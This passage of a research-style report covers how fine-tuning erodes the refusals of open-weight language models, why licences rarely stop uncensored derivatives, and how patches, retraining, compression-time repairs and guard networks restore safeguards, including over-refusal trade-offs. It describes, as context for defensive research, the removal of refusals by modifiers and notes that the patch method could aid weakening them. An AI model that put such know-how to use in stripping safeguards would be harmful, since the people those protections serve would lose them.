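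The evidence that someone agreed to a model's licence weakens with each copy. Meta's agreement is written to bind anyone who uses or distributes any part of Llama, whether or not they clicked to accept it. American courts generally require proof that a person had reasonable notice of the terms and showed agreement to them. In a 2014 case against the bookseller Barnes & Noble, the same appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms that the company had only linked to at the bottom of its web pages. A redistributor who works with hundreds of Llama models would struggle to claim ignorance of the licence. But a pupil whose homework app contains a compressed derivative has probably never seen it, and even a careful deployer may not have if an earlier modifier left it out.

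The older Gemma terms and the OpenRAIL licences require each supplier to bind the next user to the same restrictions. This works only if every supplier complies. A modifier who leaves the restrictions out breaches their own agreement, but people who download the derivative from them may have no contractual obligation to the original developer. Henderson and Lemley add that federal copyright law can override contract claims that are, in substance, copyright claims.

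Even a developer with a valid contract would have trouble getting a useful remedy for a breach. Courts award damages mainly to make up for the claimant's own losses, and Meta would find it hard to show what one hobbyist's uncensored model had cost it. An order to delete the model would be more useful, but Meta would first have to identify the person behind the account. Under Meta's agreement, disputes go to California's courts, which may have little power over a modifier abroad.

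### No known action against an uncensored derivative

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an original developer suing the maker of an uncensored derivative, or having the derivative removed, for breach of a licence. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that no developer had gone to court for money or an injunction over its terms of use, although people regularly broke them. The RAIL Initiative's hypothetical examples of enforcement begin with a friendly message to the modifier, followed by a complaint to the hub and, as a last resort, court action. Meta gives an address for reporting violations of its policy. Developers may have settled some cases privately, but the thousands of uncensored models still on Hugging Face suggest that they seldom try to enforce their licences.

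Meta also has reasons not to sue. If it sued over one derivative and a court ruled that copyright does not cover weights, the ruling would weaken every other condition in its licence, including the requirement that companies with more than 700 million monthly users ask for permission. Winning would remove one model but leave other people's copies in place, and it would annoy developers Meta wants to attract to Llama.

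In October, Hugging Face took down a derivative of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai could not have demanded this on the ground that someone had changed the model, because the MIT licence allowed the modifier to remove the refusals and publish the result.

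## A safety patch tested on public fine-tunes

Even where no licence requires a repair, someone other than the modifier may be able to make one. Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, tested this in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) on models that other people had fine-tuned and published on Hugging Face. They made one small file of weight changes for each original model and attached it to that model's fine-tunes. On small Llama models, the patch raised the average safety score above the original model's, but it made three of the eight models worse overall. On larger models, it helped less or had greater drawbacks. The AI graders disagreed so often that the size of every effect is uncertain.

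### How harmless training data weakens refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, a 2023 paper by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, gave early evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The researchers assembled 330 harmful instructions covering uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate each answer for harm from 1 to 5. They then trained Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a popular collection of ordinary instructions and answers, using the officially recommended settings. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Training in larger steps and smaller batches generally did more damage.

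Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations. A model may lose the effects of its refusal training as its weights change, or training it to be as helpful as possible may work against training it to decline. Either could apply to Mira's fine-tune of Larch.

Later experiments had similar results. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that Llama 2 and Mistral models complied with more harmful requests after training on maths problems, on judging the sentiment of short texts, or on code. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites studies in which training on 100 harmless examples was enough to severely damage a model's safeguards. It adds that filters for toxic training data cannot catch such examples, because they contain nothing toxic.

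In all of these experiments, the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves. Published fine-tunes are more varied. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared public medical fine-tunes with the models they came from and found that Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, while UltraMedical was safer. Medical training therefore does not always weaken refusals, but a clinic cannot assume that it has left them intact.

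### Which models Han and Takahashi chose

Han and Takahashi started from a January 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face. They ranked original models of 1 to 2 billion parameters by their number of derivatives and collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of the top four. A keyword filter kept 1,298 whose descriptions used terms related to fine-tuning or safety. They then used a language model to check what each description covered. It classified 1,067 as explaining the model's task and 362 as identifying the training data, but only 147 as documenting any safety aim or measure.

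The researchers hand-picked a varied selection from the better-documented models. The main test used eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four of Qwen3-1.7B. The selection includes models for programming, cybersecurity advice and operating other software, and one whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals. The researchers later added four derivatives each of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The averages therefore describe these 20 models, not the whole hub.

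### The four scores

Each model answered prompts from 15 public tests and received four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The safety score is the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not comply with, averaged over five tests. The cyber score is the same measure for five tests made up of requests for hacking help. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered. Many of these requests sound alarming. General ability is accuracy on two tests of knowledge and reasoning.

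The overall score is the plain average of the four, so a ten-point gain on reasoning puzzles offsets a ten-point loss in safety. Few people deploying a homework app would accept that trade. All the models also received the same instruction to decline unsafe requests, so a deployer who used different instructions, or none, might see different behaviour.

### What the fine-tunes had lost

The Llama derivatives averaged 50.9 for safety, compared with 55.8 for the original model. They also scored 4.8 points lower on cyber misuse and 9.5 lower on general ability, but 2.6 higher on over-refusal because they answered more harmless requests. The Qwen derivatives averaged 64.7 for safety, compared with the original's 64.0, but their over-refusal score fell from 46.4 to 26.3.

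The Llama average overstates how much safety people lost by accident. One of the eight derivatives is the version of Llama that Meta trained before teaching it to follow instructions and refuse requests, so it had no refusal training to lose. Without it, the average loss falls to 3.1 points. Two others were probably built from that early version, so they never had Meta's refusals either. Both differ from the original by 18.3% at the layer where Han and Takahashi compared weights, the same as the early version, while the remaining five differ by less than 4%. Those five lost an average of only 0.9 points of safety.

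The clearest signs of accidental erosion are in models for writing code. Sushi-Coder, a Qwen derivative for competitive programming, lost 13.5 points on safety, and LeetCoder, an 8-billion-parameter Llama derivative for similar puzzles, lost 13.3. Han and Takahashi found no safety note in either model's description. Neither loss is visible in the averages. The four 8-billion-parameter Llama derivatives averaged 1.4 points higher on safety than their original, even with LeetCoder among them. Among the small Qwen models, a derivative trained to use software tools gained 18.5 points on safety, but its over-refusal score fell by 29.7, so it may just have been refusing more requests of all kinds.

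A 27-billion-parameter model whose description mentions political realignment and fewer refusals scored 1.6 points higher for safety than the Qwen model it was derived from. The difference is small and comes from one model, but it suggests that someone can change a model's political answers without weakening its other refusals, which is relevant to Perplexity's R1-1776.

### How the patch works

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) count more than thirty repair methods in *SafeTune*, a software library for comparing them. Some methods retrain the model, and others act while it is running. A third group, which includes Han and Takahashi's patch, changes the finished weights. Seth and colleagues think whoever fine-tuned a model is usually best placed to repair it, but methods in the third group need neither that person's data nor their help.

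The patch takes three steps. Han and Takahashi first run the original model, with its refusals intact, on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. At the end of each prompt, they record the model's internal state, a long list of numbers. They average the states for each set and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction, a pattern of change in the internal state that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. In the main version of the patch, each layer of the model has its own direction. For the small models, this takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor.

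The second step turns each direction into a change in the weights:

ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

W is a table of weights that a layer uses to write its results into the model's internal state, and ΔW is what the patch adds to it. The direction v is a column of numbers scaled to a length of 1, and vᵀ is the same numbers written as a row. Multiplying vᵀ by W measures how strongly the existing weights push the state along that direction. Multiplying v by the result gives a table the same size as W. The patch's strength, λ, is 0.2 for the small models and 0.4 for the larger ones.

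The patch therefore strengthens a push that the layer already makes. If a request would make a layer move the internal state 10 units along v, the patched layer moves it 12 units when λ is 0.2. Movement at right angles to v does not change. Han and Takahashi store these changes as an adapter, which is small because each table of changes reduces to one column and one row.

In the third step, anyone can attach the adapter to a fine-tune of the same original, and detach it if it causes trouble. Alder could publish one for Larch, and Mira, the redistributor or the deployer could use it. The tables have to match in size. The patch only partly fitted one 27-billion-parameter coding model because its maker had cut parts out. Han and Takahashi's selection also included no compressed copies, although most uncensored models on Hugging Face are compressed. The same information could help someone weaken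 safeguards, so Han and Takahashi plan to release the adapters in stages, with a review for misuse.

### Whether one patch can fit a whole family

A single patch for every fine-tune makes most sense if the safety direction survives fine-tuning. Han and Takahashi measured this with a similarity score, where 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The five small Llama derivatives whose weights stayed close to the original scored between 0.86 and 1.00, while the early version and the two models probably built from it scored between 0.18 and 0.41.

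In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of adapters that differed only in whether the training data included safety examples. The difference between the adapters in each pair pointed in almost unrelated directions from one profession to another, so the change that made a medical adapter safe would not do the same for a legal one. Their repair tool calculates a separate correction for each adapter, and it worked on 12 of 14 adapters from a public hub.

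The two findings may be compatible, because Arazzi and colleagues started from models without refusal training. A fine-tune of a model trained to refuse may keep a direction that a shared patch can strengthen, while an adapter for a model without that training may need its own correction. But similarity did not predict which models would benefit. The small Llama model with the lowest similarity score, 0.18, gained more from Han and Takahashi's patch than any other model.

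### How much the patch recovered

The patch raised the average safety score of the eight Llama models from 50.9 to 59.3, a gain of 8.5 points before rounding. Fine-tuning had lowered the average by 4.9 points, so the patch recovered 173% of the loss. On average, the patched models scored higher for safety than the original model.

The overall score was 40.2 for the original, 36.1 for the derivatives and 38.4 after patching. Before rounding, the derivatives scored 4.2 points below the original, and the patch recovered 2.3 of those points, or about 55%.

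The average recovered half of its loss only because safety rose above the original's level. That extra safety made up for general ability, the models' largest loss, which did not recover at all, and for the over-refusal score, which fell by 2.1 points. If gains in safety counted only up to the original's level, the patch would have closed about a third of the gap. Without the early version of Llama, the gap shrinks to 2.6 points and the gain to 1.8, which is 70% of the gap. With so few models, the percentage depends heavily on which ones are included.

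For the small Qwen models, the overall score was 51.0 for the original, 43.3 for the derivatives and 46.1 after patching, which recovered 36% of the loss. Most of the gain came from the cyber score, which rose by 9.0 points. The main damage to these models was over-refusal, and the patch made that slightly worse, lowering the score from 26.3 to 24.4.

Han and Takahashi tried six versions of the patch, and one shows why a repair needs more than a safety test. It raised the Qwen models' cyber score by 26.8 points, to 86.8, but lowered their over-refusal score to 4.6, meaning they refused about 95% of the harmless requests. A seller who reported only the cyber score could present this version as the best patch.

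### SafetyLock and RESTA on the same models

Han and Takahashi also tested two older patches on the eight Llama models. *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafetyLock, which finds the parts of the original model whose activity best separates safe answers from unsafe ones, then pushes the same parts of a fine-tune towards the safe pattern. Zhu, Yang and colleagues tested it on models they had fine-tuned themselves. One of these, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Alpaca, gave the most harmful kind of answer to 54% of harmful requests before the patch and to fewer than 1% afterwards. It still responded normally to 98.1% of ordinary requests, down from 99.4%.

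The other patch is RESTA, from *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024). It subtracts the weights of the model without safety training from those of the same model with it, then adds half the difference to the fine-tune. Bhardwaj and colleagues also made their own fine-tunes of a Llama 2 model, for following instructions in three languages, writing code and solving maths problems. RESTA cut the average rate of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% for adapters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% for models with all their weights retrained.

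| Llama-3.2-1B models | Safety | Cyber | Over-refusal | General ability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Eight derivatives, unpatched | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 33.6 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| With Han and Takahashi's patch | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |

On other people's models, SafetyLock raised safety by nearly six points but almost halved the share of harmless requests that the models answered, leaving them worse overall than with no patch. This is far from the 98.1% that Zhu and colleagues reported, probably in part because the harmless requests differed. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from Alpaca, where few requests sound dangerous, while most of Han and Takahashi's do. A patch that makes a model refuse anything alarming would therefore do well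 on the Alpaca requests and badly on Han and Takahashi's. Han and Takahashi also tested much smaller models and used SafetyLock at one fixed strength.

RESTA matched Han and Takahashi's newer patch overall, improving safety less but slightly reducing over-refusal. A deployer worried mainly about misuse might choose the newer patch, while one whose users often ask innocent questions about medicines or computer security might prefer RESTA. The comparison may favour the newer patch a little, because Han and Takahashi tried six versions of their own method and only one of each of the others.

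### Where the patch failed

Three of the eight Llama models got worse overall: CyberXP, a cybersecurity assistant (down 1.1 points), Vikhr, a general assistant (down 1.8), and a coding model (down 2.0). CyberXP and Vikhr had scored higher overall than the original before the patch, so they had no overall loss to repair. Part of the problem was how Han and Takahashi derived the direction. When they replaced their harmless prompts with ordinary ones from Alpaca, Vikhr's loss of 1.8 points became a gain of 0.5. They tried this on only two models, both chosen because the standard patch had worked badly on them.

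The patch also did almost nothing for the overall scores of the two clearest cases of accidental erosion, Sushi-Coder and LeetCoder, which each gained 0.1 points. The three models trained to operate other software gained much more, between 4.1 and 5.7 points. One of them had lost 5.7 points of safety, so the patch helped in at least one likely case of accidental damage. According to Han and Takahashi, the results differ because the patch helps when a model complies with harmful requests that it could learn to refuse, and does little when the model is failing in some other way.

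Results were worse at larger sizes. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models gained an average of 0.6 points overall, about a tenth of the gap, and their over-refusal score fell by 4.4. For the 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, safety rose by 5.6 points, but over-refusal worsened by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5, leaving them 0.4 points worse overall. This is a serious limitation because both sizes are more useful to a business than a 1-billion-parameter model.

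The makers of four of the 20 models had set out to remove or bypass refusals. The patch changed these models' overall scores by +1.1, −0.8, −2.3 and +2.0 points, an average of zero. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that the patch adds 20% to whatever push remains along the safety direction, which achieves very little if a modifier has removed nearly all of it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the early version of Llama gained 6.1 points despite never having had refusal training. In any case, a hub could not count on this patch to make an uncensored model safe to distribute.

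Han and Takahashi tested fixed lists of prompts and did not try adaptive attacks, in which someone keeps rewording a request until a particular model complies. Zhu and colleagues tested SafetyLock against four attacks of this general kind on one of their own fine-tunes, and it cut the success rates from 70–98% to 2–14%. Nobody knows whether Han and Takahashi's newer patch would do as well. They also derived the patch from other prompts in the same public tests that they used for scoring, so it may work less well on unfamiliar requests.

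### How far to trust the scores

Three language models graded each answer, and the majority label was used. Each grader had to choose between two labels, such as "refusal" and "accept". On 275,966 answers from patched models, all three agreed only 22.4% of the time, less than the 25% expected if each had chosen by coin toss. This suggests that the graders were applying the instructions differently, not just making occasional mistakes.

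The choice of grader can reverse the main result. In a check that left out two of the small Llama models, safety scores rose by 12.1 points after the patch with the largest grader but fell by 0.1 with each of the other two. For the small Qwen models, with one left out, the changes with the three graders were −3.0, +2.0 and −22.0 points. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, also found that estimates of harmful compliance depend strongly on the grader when answers are borderline. It recommends using several different graders, as Han and Takahashi did, but a majority vote helps only if most of the graders are usually right.

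Some evidence suggests that the majority was right on the easier tests. A separate AI agent checked 240 answers from each of four tests. It agreed with the majority on 95.4% of answers to a multiple-choice knowledge test and 79.2% of answers to a standard set of harmful requests. On a set of hacking requests, it agreed only 52.5% of the time, again about the rate expected by chance. Han and Takahashi did not have people label a sample.

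Weak models are also hard to grade. The original small Llama model scored only 16.9 for general ability, and its derivatives averaged 7.3. One of the two tests behind these scores is multiple choice, where guessing among four options would earn about 25. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) warns that fine-tuned models can produce incoherent text, which makes automated safety judgments unreliable. In one of Han and Takahashi's examples, a larger coding model, with 27 billion parameters, was asked to encourage drug use. Its answer began with a string of punctuation marks, and the majority label was that it had complied.

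The deliberately uncensored small Llama model is another reason for caution, because it scored only 1.9 points below the original for safety. Sokhansanj found a far wider gap between modified and unmodified models. The two studies tested different models, and whoever modified this one may have removed its refusals badly. But Han and Takahashi's safety score may also be too coarse to distinguish a model that refuses from one that does not.

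The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. As a check, Han and Takahashi replaced the graders with simple rules, mainly a search for stock phrases such as "I cannot". By that measure, the patch raised average safety at all four model sizes, by between 1.2 and 13.3 points. It also lowered the largest models' score for avoiding over-refusal by 27.3 points, compared with 7.6 under the majority vote. So the patch probably does make models refuse more, including when they should not.

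A gap of a point or two between models means little. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two models and found that harmfulness scores differed even between versions trained with the same data and settings but a different random starting point. If Mira fine-tuned Larch again, even with the same conversations, she would have to retest it.

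Han and Takahashi recommend that organisations with strict safety requirements score a model with and without the patch before releasing it, and withhold the model if too much risk remains. They regard attaching the patch without testing as a stopgap or a measure for low-stakes uses. A redistributor could automatically attach the patch to hundreds of queued models, but without testing them, it would not know which ones the patch had made worse.

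## Other ways to restore safeguards, and whether the repairs reach users

Han and Takahashi's patch is one of several ways to restore refusals after fine-tuning. Other researchers retrain the damaged model, repair it while compressing it, or run a guard alongside it, and most report much larger improvements than the patch achieved. They worked mainly with small models that they had damaged themselves, so their methods may work less well on public fine-tunes. There is very little evidence that people install repairs. The best-documented repair is a version of DeepSeek-R1 that Microsoft retrained and published in 2025, but few people seem to have used it.

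### Retraining a damaged model

The most direct repair is to train the model again on examples of safe answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B after training both to comply with harmful requests. They took the position of a company that wants to use a stranger's model without knowing how the stranger altered it. They compared six training methods and repair sets of 500 and 950 examples. Three automated classifiers judged the models' answers to 1,900 unsafe questions by majority vote. People who labelled 200 answers agreed with the classifiers 84% of the time.

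For Llama, the most effective method was usually direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers to the same question. It worked less well after two of the six kinds of harmful training, and it noticeably reduced the model's general ability. The choice of examples also mattered. In one test with the smaller set and a different training method, the share of unsafe answers fell only from 74% to 63%. The original Llama had given unsafe answers to 35% of the questions, so this repair reversed less than a third of the increase caused by the harmful training.

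Retraining can also make a model less capable or less safe. After one repair, a Llama model's average score on four tests of ability fell from 77.5 to 55.8. Gemma 2 had resisted most of the harmful training, and three of the six repair methods then made it less safe. A deployer who retrained every downloaded model as a precaution, without testing it before and after, could damage some that didn't need repair.

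Li, Si and colleagues (2026) had better results with SafeReAct, a method they describe in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, although they tested it on models whose makers had not set out to remove refusals. Four of these, reasoning models like DeepSeek's R1, complied with between 23% and 45% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test. Two of the models gave fewer harmful responses when the researchers added safety instructions or examples to the prompt, and also when they switched off the parts of the network most closely tied to reasoning. This suggests that the models could still refuse, but their reasoning training was overriding the refusals.

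Li, Si and colleagues repair a model by first making a temporary copy with those reasoning parts switched off, so that it refuses more often. They then train a small adapter for the full model to bring its internal states close to those of the refusing copy on harmful prompts and leave them unchanged on ordinary ones. Nobody has to write sample refusals, and the training takes 300 steps on one data-centre graphics processor. Compliance on JailbreakBench fell to 0–1%, and scores on two maths tests fell by at most two points. The share of harmless requests that the models refused rose only from 2–3% to 3–4%.

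The JailbreakBench figures probably overstate slightly how well the method works, because the researchers also used that test to decide how much of the network to switch off. They used examples from another test, AdvBench, for the same step. On XSTest, which they used only for evaluation, harmful responses fell from 8–27% to 2–5%.

Li, Si and colleagues also repaired two fine-tunes that other people had published. A finance model's compliance with harmful requests fell from 47% to 3%. For UltraMedical, a medical model, compliance fell from 66% to 6%, while accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 77% to 74%. In the separate tests on controlling medical robots, UltraMedical had been safer than the model it was fine-tuned from, so a clinic would be unwise to rely on a single safety test.

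Retraining suits a modifier like Mira, who has the full weights and can use her own conversations to check that the model still answers questions about furniture. A redistributor could also retrain models, but would need a powerful processor and suitable examples for each kind of fine-tune in its queue.

### Repairs a redistributor could apply in bulk

A patch that fits every fine-tune of the same original would be much quicker to apply. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed for companies that fine-tune a model on a customer's data and then run it for the customer. Preparing the patch for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about 21 minutes on a machine with eight data-centre processors. Adding it to a fine-tune then took 0.41 seconds, excluding the time to load and save the model.

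Han and Takahashi calculate their patch from the undamaged original, whereas Li, He and colleagues train theirs on a copy that they progressively damage. They first train the copy briefly on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples, which weakens its refusals. Then they hold the copy fixed and adjust a small adapter so that the two together refuse harmful requests and still perform ordinary tasks. They repeat these steps many times, so the adapter has to work on both lightly and badly damaged versions. Training on damaged versions was essential, because an adapter trained only on the undamaged original raised the share of safe responses from 9.6% to 16.0%, while the full procedure raised it to 100%.

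The researchers tested the patch on fine-tunes of the Llama model and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. They had trained some of these on harmful examples alone and others on a mixture of harmful examples and ordinary tasks. The patch raised the share of safe responses from 1–20% to 94–100%. Accuracy at summarising conversations, writing database queries and solving maths problems stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched models.

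Those tests used clearly harmful or clearly harmless requests. The adapter learned to give the same one-sentence refusal to every harmful prompt, and Li, He and colleagues left over-refusal for later work. That is a significant gap, because over-refusal was the main drawback of Han and Takahashi's patch on larger models. The researchers also assume that customers never receive the weights. If a redistributor published a patched model, someone could remove the refusals again, but people looking for a furniture-shop assistant would have little reason to.

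A few redistributors make most of the compressed copies, so a repair during compression could reach many models without help from the people who fine-tuned them. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this. Some compression programs adjust their settings to limit the loss of quality, and Q-realign adjusts the same settings to restore refusals as well.

In the original model, harmful and harmless prompts produce clearly distinct internal states, but fine-tuning blurs the difference. Tan and colleagues train a simple classifier on each layer of the original to find the line between the two groups. They then compress the fine-tune with settings that keep its states for harmless prompts close to what they were and push its states for harmful prompts back across the line. The classifiers take about ten minutes to train on an ordinary processor and work for any fine-tune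 of the same original. The whole repair takes about 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. The repair lowered the harmful score from 44 to 9 for Llama 2, from 67 to 4 for Gemma 2 and from 60 to 6 for Qwen2.5. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.5 and 2.3 points. When the data contained no harmful examples, Llama 2's score was only 3 before the repair and just under 1 afterwards. The large improvements therefore apply more to contaminated training data than to the kind of erosion that affected Mira's model.

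Q-realign's running time could put redistributors off, because simple compression of a 7-billion-parameter model usually takes minutes. One student has published more than 26,000 repackaged models, and running Q-realign on that many 7-billion-parameter models would take a single graphics card almost two years. Redistributors might also have to change their software, because the method needs a compression program with adjustable settings. Tan and colleagues tested it at eight bits per weight, while copies for laptops often use about four. Redistributors who take requests for uncensored models would defeat the purpose of that service by restoring the models' refusals.

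### A guard for deployers

A deployer can leave the model unchanged and check requests before the model answers them. General-purpose filters already do this, but *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) makes a separate guard for each fine-tune. The guard is a small network, 3–4% of the model's size, that uses the model's internal states to score each request for harm. If the score is above a threshold, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

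Training a new guard for every fine-tune would be slow, so Aliev and colleagues trained another network to generate guards. They fine-tuned an original model on 18 datasets, trained a separate guard for each resulting model, and taught the generator to predict a guard's weights from the model's internal states. For a new fine-tune, the deployer runs about 50 typical prompts through the model and gets a guard in under a minute on one data-centre processor. Someone must first train the generator for that original model, and the developer would be a natural choice. If Alder published one for Larch, every deployer of a Larch fine-tune could use it.

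The researchers tested guards on fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, using 12 datasets that the generator had not seen. Without a guard, the fine-tunes gave harmful responses to an average of 19–31% of requests, depending on the model and the test. Adding one cut the rate to below 1% for every fine-tune and lowered average task accuracy by 0.8 points for Llama and 0.2 points for Qwen.

One Llama model lost more accuracy, falling from 94.1% to 90.6% at sorting news articles by topic. Since the guard does not change the answers to requests it lets through, it must have blocked at least 3.5% of those articles by mistake. The only harmless requests Aliev and colleagues tested were ordinary tasks like this one, not requests that sound alarming, where over-refusal is most likely.

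They also compared their guards with Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose filter from Meta with 12 billion parameters. On one test, Llama Guard 4 missed 53.6% of harmful requests, while the harmful response rate with their own guards was 0.1%. The missed requests must include many that the models would have refused anyway, because the Llama fine-tunes gave harmful responses to an average of 22.4% of the requests in that test with no filter. The guards had also been trained on other examples from the same collection. On two tests that were new to both, Llama Guard 4 missed about 6.5% of harmful requests and the guards' average harmful response rate was 0.0%. This comparison is fairer, but it still sets missed requests against harmful responses.

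### How the repairs compare

The figures below come from different tests and models, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. The fourth column shows harmful responses, except for compression, where it shows the harmful score.

| Repair | Who could apply it | Work for each fine-tune | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on safe answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Modifier, or a deployer with the full weights | A training run on 500 to 950 examples | 74% to 63% in a weak case |
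| Reactivating refusals (Li, Si and colleagues) | Modifier, or a deployer with the full weights | 300 training steps on one data-centre processor | 23–45% to 0–1% |
| Learned patch (Li, He and colleagues) | Fine-tuning service, and possibly a redistributor or hub | 0.41 seconds, once someone has made the patch | 80–99% to 0–6% |
| Repair during compression (Tan and colleagues) | Redistributor | 40 minutes on a gaming card | 44–67 to 4–9 |
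| Guard beside the model (Aliev and colleagues) | Deployer, or a hub that runs the model | Under a minute, once someone has trained the generator | 19–31% to below 1% |

Results for a single method can vary widely between tests. Li, He and colleagues found that RESTA, the older patch that did as well overall as Han and Takahashi's on small Llama models, raised safe responses to 99% in a Llama model fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. In another, fine-tuned on a different set of 1,000 examples, the rate after the patch was 8%, slightly lower than with no repair.

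OneShot, which briefly retrains a fine-tune on a single safety example, is similarly unpredictable. Aliev and colleagues found that it cut harmful responses from Llama fine-tunes to about 2% or less on average, but average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 54.0%. Li, He and colleagues found that it hardly affected a Llama model's summaries or maths, but accuracy at writing database queries fell from 81% to 19%. Both teams were comparing OneShot with their own method and may have chosen poor settings for it, but that alone is unlikely to explain such large drops. Anyone who applies a repair needs to test how well the model does its intended task, as well as whether it refuses harmful requests.

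None of the five studies tested a model with more than 32 billion parameters, a tenth the size of GLM-5.3. The two patching and compression studies tested nothing larger than 9 billion. None of the five tried to repair a sample of the uncensored models on Hugging Face. Zhang and colleagues and Li, He and colleagues came closest by training models on harmful data, but many modifiers now remove refusals by editing the weights directly.

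A hub could apply the quick methods to many models if developers supplied the patches. Hugging Face already has permission from uploaders to modify public models, so it could offer a repaired copy beside the original. Replacing the original files would be riskier because applications may depend on the model's exact behavior. For models that run on its own computers, the hub could add a guard without changing the files.

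### Microsoft's version of DeepSeek-R1

In April 2025, Microsoft published MAI-DS-R1, a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1. Like Perplexity with R1-1776, Microsoft tried to remove R1's political restrictions, but it also tried to strengthen the model's other refusals. It had no known obligation to do either, since DeepSeek had released R1 under the MIT licence.

According to Microsoft's model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, the training data combined 110,000 examples about safety and declining requests, from a public collection called Tulu 3, with about 350,000 examples in several languages on topics where people had reported bias in R1. Microsoft's Azure catalogue entry, *MAI DS R1*, adds that R1 itself wrote the reasoning and answers for both sets. Microsoft therefore had to decide which of R1's refusals to keep.

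Microsoft tested MAI-DS-R1 on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages about topics that R1 would not discuss properly. It answered 99.3% of them, the same share as R1-1776, and its answers were more relevant. In a second test, on 320 harmful requests that included some about chemical and biological threats and cybercrime, it produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1-1776. It also performed about as well as R1 on general knowledge and reasoning. Microsoft ran these tests on its own model, but they are good evidence that a third party can remove one kind of refusal and strengthen another.

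The model was easy to try at first. GitHub (2025) announced on 17 April that developers could use it for free through its model service. It was also available on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to companies running AI models. But OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI* (2025) shows that no provider has served it there since 12 December 2025, less than eight months after its release. In October 2025, the Microsoft model card showed 284 downloads in the previous month and no company offering to run the model through Hugging Face.

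Other open-weight models get far more downloads, including gpt-oss-120b with over three million a month. At its October rate, MAI-DS-R1 would take 19 months to reach the 5,500 downloads that Sokhansanj found for the average uncensored repository. However, most uncensored models are small enough for a home computer, while MAI-DS-R1 has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 1.3 terabytes, so few people could run it. The hub's count also leaves out people who used the model through GitHub or a hosting company.

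R1 and R1-1776 are fairer comparisons because they are the same size as Microsoft's version. Their download counts for the same month would help show whether people were avoiding Microsoft's version or very large models in general. The available evidence on R1-1776, its likes and derivatives, measures popularity rather than use, but it shows that at least some people wanted an altered R1. It doesn't show that users preferred Perplexity's version because it had weaker safeguards, and that version may have benefited from coming out first.

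The low download count and the loss of OpenRouter's providers show that a well-known company can publish a repair, report good results and still reach few people through those channels. Hosting companies choose models for price, speed and demand, and newer reasoning models kept appearing during 2025. Nothing in MAI-DS-R1 obliged anyone running R1 to switch to it.

### How far updates spread

There is little direct evidence on how often improvements to an original model reach its derivatives. Improvements are unlikely to carry over automatically, because fine-tunes, merges and compressed copies normally have their own complete sets of weights.

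Adapters are a partial exception, because a user loads one together with the original model. If Alder replaced Larch's files under the same name, software that fetched the latest version would combine the repaired Larch with adapters made for the old one. This could improve refusals, but it could also make the adapters work less well, because their makers trained them on the old weights. Careful developers therefore tie an application to one exact version of a model, which also prevents the application from receiving repairs.

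Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. A patch like the one from Li, He and colleagues takes 0.41 seconds to add, so patching all 146 derivatives of the IBM model that Laufer and colleagues traced would take about a minute, plus loading and saving. Getting the repaired versions to users is harder. Each account owner would have to test and publish the result, redistributors would have to compress it again, and deployers would have to replace the copy they were using.

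Download figures suggest that many people stay with old versions, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Mistral AI's first instruction-following model, although the Mistral model had also been available to download for longer than its successor. People might respond faster to a warning about a serious safety fault, but an update can still break a working application.

Mira could make the repair more likely to reach users by replacing the files in her existing repository, so that new downloads include it. She could also explain the fault on the model's page and write to the redistributor. The homework app would still use the old compressed copy until its developer noticed. Hubs could notify people who had downloaded a model when its maker reported a safety fault, but Hugging Face doesn't know who many of those people are.

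### People who want no refusals

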